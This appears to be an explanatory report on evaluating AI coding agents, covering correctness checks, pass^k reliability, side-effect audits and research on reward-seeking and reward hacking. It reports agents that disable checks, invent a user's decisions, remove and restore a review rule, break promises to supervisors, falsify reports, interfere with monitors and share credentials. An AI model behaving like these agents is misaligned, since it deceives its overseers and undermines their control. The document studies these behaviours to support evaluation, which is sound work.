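What an agent writes in a transcript can be good evidence that it had a plan. If it writes that a check will block its work and then disables the check, it probably did so deliberately. The text is weaker evidence of why the agent formed the plan. Models learn to write from human text, in which people who work together talk about helping their peers. An agent could also write about helping its peers because training had rewarded it for cooperating with sub-agents, whether or not it had anything like loyalty.

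Memorable quotations can also mislead readers about how common a motive is. METR's analysts labelled the motives of 100 agents. They gave 97 a label for interest in the grader, and only 21 a label for helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. A reader who saw only the most striking passages would probably have ranked these motives differently.

An agent's confession needs the same caution. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent that invented its user's decisions wrote that it had been "effectively making up all the decisions myself". AISI's results show that models' accounts of their own conduct are unreliable, but the sixteen empty answers in the transcript prove the fabrication even without the confession.

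Innocent motives are no easier to establish. Transluce attributes many severe cases of evasion to "overeagerness", because the agents reasoned that skipping a check was pragmatic or that their change was too small to need one. That describes the reasoning well, but an agent trained to finish tasks quickly might write the same justification for skipping any check that slowed it down.

AISI and Transluce avoid much of this difficulty by defining cheating and overselling in terms of what the agent did and what information it had. Investigators can treat a motive as a hypothesis and look for conditions where it predicts different behavior than other explanations do. For example, if agents kept sharing discoveries when sharing could not affect any agent's score, the pursuit of scores alone would not explain their cooperation.

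## Testing whether a strategy is safe, reliable and understood

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to speed up a project's tests, which take 20 minutes to run. The agent writes a script that caches each test's result with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the test file and the source files it loads. On later runs, the script skips any test whose fingerprint has not changed and reports the stored result. The tests now finish in three minutes. The user had not thought of caching and must decide whether to keep the script.

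Four questions help with that decision, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Test | For the cached tests |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result correct? | Compare it with a standard the agent did not produce | Run all the tests with and without the cache, and compare every outcome |
| Does the approach work repeatedly? | Repeat the task, then vary the conditions | Make the same request many times, on several projects |
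| Did the agent stay within scope and avoid side effects? | Compare the system before and after, and read the log in between | Look for altered settings, shared files and removed checks |
| Why did the agent choose it? | Change one condition at a time | See whether the agent still caches when a cache can't help the user |

A script can pass three of these tests and fail the other. If the agent built a sound cache only because the task was timed, the user has a good script but little reason to trust the agent with the next timed task, which may have no sound shortcut.

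### Is the result correct?

A checker can certify some work regardless of how the agent produced it. For example, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean. The proof is equally valid whether the agent found a step by insight or by trying thousands of variants. People only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind and that the proof adds no extra assumptions.

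Software rarely comes with such a complete statement of what it should do. A project's tests cover part of what its users want, and held-out tests cover a little more. The cache is easier to judge than most programs because it has one exact requirement, which is that it should report the same outcomes as a full run on any version of the project. An evaluator can run the tests both ways on a few hundred old versions, then plant changes that ought to make a test fail. The results might look like this:

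| Planted change | Full run | Cached run |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in a source file that the test loads | Fails | Fails |
| A wrong value in a settings file | Fails | Passes |
| A faulty new version of an outside library | Fails | Passes |
| A security certificate that expires overnight | Fails | Passes |

The cache gives three false passes because its fingerprint leaves out settings, libraries and the date. The agent can add these, but no number of comparisons will prove that it has found every input. A stronger method is to run each test in a sandbox that blocks access to any file not included in the fingerprint. If the fingerprint omits a file that the test needs, the test then causes an error immediately instead of a false pass months later. Blocking files doesn't cover the clock or random numbers, which need separate treatment.

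### Does the approach work repeatedly?

A user who keeps this one script needs to know how often it fails, but a company that lets the agent handle such requests unattended needs to know how often the agent writes a good script.

If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed is

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on eight attempts in a row. This measure, pass^*k*, is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, and it is the better guide for unattended work. Many benchmarks instead report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is over 99.999% for the same agent with eight attempts. Pass@*k* suits work like Lean proofs, where a checker can pick out a successful attempt.

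To estimate pass^*k* from *n* attempts with *c* successes, evaluators calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For *k* = 8, the estimate is 1 if all ten attempts succeed, but 9/45, or 0.2, if only nine do. Because a single failure changes the estimate so much, ten attempts at one task are too few for a reliable estimate, and evaluators need more attempts or an average over many tasks.

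In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) used this measure to study how the design of an agent's tools affects its behaviour. They had three models attempt 65 bug-fixing tasks ten times with each of six sets of tools, for a total of 11,700 runs. The sets allowed roughly the same actions but presented them differently. One offered only a shell. Another added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, and a third added a search tool that accepts questions in plain English. In a fourth, the agent wrote blocks of Python code instead of calling tools. The last two added places to write down hypotheses or general notes.

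Average success rates were similar across the six sets for any one model, but the chance of nine successes in a row was not:

| Model | Shell only | Shell and simple tools | Shell and plain-English search | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 23.5% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 29.5% | 25.2% |

Only the simple tools helped all three models. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 4.7×" is Qwen's rise from 2.0% to 9.4%, but Qwen is still unreliable on most tasks. The two stronger models gained 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points. Xu and colleagues think the simple tools help because they reduce malformed commands and broken edits, which weak models make most often.

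In the same data, success was spread unevenly across tasks. With only a shell, Sonnet 4.5 had a pass^5 of 29.6%. If every task were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of 78% per attempt and a pass^9 of about 11%. The actual pass^9 was 25.2%, more than twice as high, because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely or never. A user therefore needs to know which kind of task theirs is, which a benchmark average doesn't show.

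Repeating a task under identical conditions also doesn't show whether an agent would still succeed if the conditions changed. Xu and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with the two open-weight models on other bug fixes, new features and debugging, and the effects went in the same direction. The effects of changing a prompt are harder to generalise. In ImpossibleBench, for example, stricter prompts worked far better on short puzzles than on larger projects. An evaluator who tests new wording and a new environment separately could miss a failure that occurs only when both change.

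Useful conditions to vary when testing the cache include the wording of the request, the size of the project, the operating system and whether several people run the tests at once. The evaluator should report the result under the worst condition as well as the average. The evaluator should also separately check tests that fail only occasionally. If a test with a timing fault happens to pass when the script first stores its result, the cache will keep returning a pass until the code changes, hiding the fault.

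### Did the agent stay within scope?

A grader that only times the tests will miss most side effects. An evaluator can find them by comparing the state of the whole system before and after the run, including files, settings, permissions, running programs, scheduled jobs and accounts. The request should account for every difference. Here, a new script, a cache folder and one changed line in the project's settings would be reasonable. It would be a problem if the agent had put the cache on a shared drive where colleagues' runs also read it, stored test output that contains passwords, or removed the rule that all tests must run before a release.

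The final state may not show what an agent did wrong during the run. One agent in Transluce's study removed a review requirement, merged its own code and then restored the requirement. Evaluators therefore also need a log that the agent can't edit. They also have to look outside the machine for messages, published code and accounts, like those that agents left on GitHub during AISI's test.

The meaning of a clean result depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent could write only to the project folder, the absence of damage elsewhere is evidence that the restriction worked, but it doesn't show what the agent would do with wider access. The log should include blocked attempts, because they show what the agent tried to do. Evaluators can also use dummy systems to test whether an agent given more access than it needs uses the extra. In ordinary work, it should get only the access the job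 requires.

Testers can check that a change is reversible by undoing it. They delete the script and the cache, restore the settings, run the full tests and compare the system with the original record. They can't recall a sent email this way, or a faulty version that customers installed because a test wrongly passed, so actions like these need approval in advance.

#### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose an evaluator runs the agent 300 times and finds no harmful side effects. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution to

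(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, a failure rate as high as 1% is still compatible with the evidence. (The two-sided interval used above for AISI's runs would put the limit at about 1.3%.) A company that gives the agent 5,000 jobs a day could then see 50 failures a day. The evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

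The runs must also be independent and resemble the intended use. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and whether a side effect occurs depends almost entirely on the task, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent runs, and the limit is about 10%. The rule also assumes that the checks catch every failure. Restrictions on access therefore matter even after a long clean record. A sandbox that can't reach the release system prevents a whole class of damage without anyone having to estimate how often the agent would cause it.

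### Why did the agent choose it?

The agent may have created the cache to save the user time or to improve a timed score. The idea may also have come from the harness, or from a cache folder left by another program. The agent would respond differently to a change in conditions under each explanation, so the evaluator changes one condition, keeps the rest the same and runs each version many times.

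To test whether an agent caches results to help the user or to raise its score, the evaluator could tell it that the user starts each day on a clean machine, where any stored results are lost, and that a grader will time a second run on the same machine. A cache would then improve the score without helping the user. Suppose the agent cached in 45 of 50 runs before this change. If it still does so in 43 of 50, it is probably pursuing the score. If the number drops to five, the user's needs seem to matter more to it. The evaluator could also make an irrelevant change, such as renaming a folder, to measure how much the count varies when neither the user's needs nor the scoring has changed.

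The study of tool design is an experiment of this kind because it changed the tools while keeping the model and tasks the same. With plain-English search, agents read a wider range of files and found over 11% more of the relevant ones, but their final fixes were hardly more varied. With Python, they needed up to 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens because they combined several operations in one block of code. Someone who saw only those transcripts might credit the model with an efficient habit that partly came from its tools. Giving agents places to write notes made little difference because they mostly wrote down what they would have reasoned anyway.

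### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The experiment with the clean machine has a weakness, which is that a capable model may recognise the conflict in its prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants to see. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this by changing the model's beliefs through training and leaving them out of the prompt. Their aim was to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The method has four steps:

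1. Choose a harmless coding habit, such as using single or double quotation marks.
2. Have a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, from a fictional world where OpenAI's grader prefers single quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes. The documents describe these preferences but never how AI models respond to them, so there is no behaviour to imitate.
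3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare what they write.

If *R* is the share of programs that use single quotes, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader prefers single, leadership double) − *R*(grader prefers double, leadership single)

A positive gap means the grader's preference outweighs the leadership's. The researchers also paired the grader with users and with a fictional European law. For most comparisons, they converted the rates to log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

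Swapping both preferences was necessary because in early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models assumed that others shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers' explanation, that this version was weakly trained, is plausible. Still, the error suggests that the method is more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for determining whom a single version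 tries to please.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

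The most serious experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. Each figure comes from about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise, believing the reverse | Gap |
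|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Its behaviour changed when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that its developers wanted the task done. A similar gap appeared in a task that pressured the agent to falsify reports. Honest behaviour in a test may therefore depend on the model's belief that someone is grading honesty.

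These results come from one training run of one model family and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not look for. On 4 December, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, reported failing to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could also mean that the set-up was poor.

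### Reward hackers that were otherwise well behaved

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On a choice between two ways of building a list, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the training seems to have taught these models something broader than a few specific cheats.

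In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the same two base models with reinforcement learning on varied coding environments with exploitable flaws, without telling the models about the flaws. Both models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. After training, both also cheated more in environments they had not trained on.

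One of those environments timed a long calculation. The researchers expected the model to use more processors than it was allowed, but it mostly did the calculation in advance and reused the result while the timer ran. This is technically similar to the caching example, but the cache saves the user time on later runs, whereas the advance calculation reduced only the measured time.

Yudelson and Ivanov then looked for other kinds of misalignment. They ran six behavioural evaluations, which covered sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, among other things. Both models scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, both before and after. The researchers also found nothing worrying when they talked with the models or asked about their goals.

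Other researchers have had different results. Betley and colleagues (2025) made models broadly malicious by training them on examples of insecure code. Researchers at Anthropic found sabotage and other misalignment after a model learned to reward hack. AISI tried to reproduce that result and found the misalignment only inconsistently. In the Anthropic and AISI experiments, the models first read documents describing the hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest this may have led the models to associate reward hacking with a malicious character. They could test this by repeating their training with and without such documents. They also say their own training may have been too short or too narrow.

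They conclude that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward, since in unfamiliar settings the models often tried one exploit and stopped. This seems to conflict with the large gaps that Højmark and colleagues measured in similar models. However, those models could learn what the grader wanted from the synthetic documents, while the models in unfamiliar environments had to find out for themselves and rarely explored much. In one guessing game, they took the best-rewarded action once they had come across it. Both results can hold, because a model can care about its score and still be bad at working out how it is scored.

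Yudelson and Ivanov found no misalignment in evaluations without an obvious or guessable score, but an experiment at Anthropic suggests that this result may depend on how the evaluations look. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. It refused harmful requests as reliably as the ordinary model, but the researchers could get it to comply by adding a statement that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. The natural next experiment is to repeat Yudelson and Ivanov's evaluations with a visible grader and change nothing else.

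### A prediction about varied training

Training on a wider variety of tasks may not prevent such habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

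Suppose, as a simplified example, that a developer has enough computation for 10,000 training runs. With ten environments, training can reinforce a trick that works in only one of them up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it can reinforce that trick only ten times. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, can be reinforced in all 10,000 runs either way, so adding environments weakens the narrow tricks that compete with it. Trying to do the task well also works in every environment. It can compete with reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards good work, but flawed graders give reward-seeking an advantage.

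An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments were diverse enough. Yudelson and Ivanov's results neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. Their environments were more varied than AISI's, but nearly all involved software, and Yudelson and Ivanov list insufficient variety as one possible reason why reward-seeking did not generalise further. A direct test would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, using the same amount of computation for each, then measure each copy with the contrasting documents.

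### Would strict rules have prevented the cache?

Allowing the agent to change only the files named in the request would have ruled out the caching script and many other useful ideas. Strict limits can block useful work, and CAISI had to relax one ban because it had kept agents from doing ordinary research.

The objection is strongest against rules that list permitted methods, because nobody can list a method they haven't thought of. Rules about effects allow more unanticipated methods. An agent could be allowed to build anything in its own copy of the project but need approval to change shared files, remove a check or contact anyone. It could then write the cache, run it beside the full tests, present the differences and ask before installing it. Thaman's benchmark offers some support, since similar limits there removed most shortcuts with almost no drop in task success. But those tasks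 had a known legitimate solution, so the result doesn't show how many useful inventions the limits would prevent.

Evaluators could measure that loss by giving agents the same open-ended tasks under strict and loose rules. Reviewers who don't know which rules applied would count the useful and harmful inventions in each set. The comparison should also include the time people spend on approvals, because a user who gets fifty requests a day may start to approve them without reading. If the strict rules block many useful inventions and prevent little harm, the developer should relax them.

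### From one agent to a group

An agent can pass all four tests on its own and still contribute to a failure in a group. Suppose 20 agents share the cache and one wrongly records a test as passed. The other 19 skip that test and build on code that doesn't work, although each would have found the fault by running the test itself. To check for this, an evaluator can plant a false entry in a shared cache, then record how many agents rely on it, whether any reruns the test, and whether a correction reaches the others.

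Rare behaviour is also more likely to appear in a large group. If one agent in a thousand would look for exposed credentials, a test of 300 separate agents will probably include none that do. Among 1,000 agents working at once, the chance that at least one looks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents can communicate, one may find credentials that all of them can use, as when a single agent posted Hugging Face credentials on OpenAI's message board. Testing one agent with an empty package store could not have shown how hundreds of others would respond to that post.

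The rule of three applies to groups too, but each group counts as one run. Ten clean trials with 30 agents each involve 300 agents but count as only ten runs, so the group failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.
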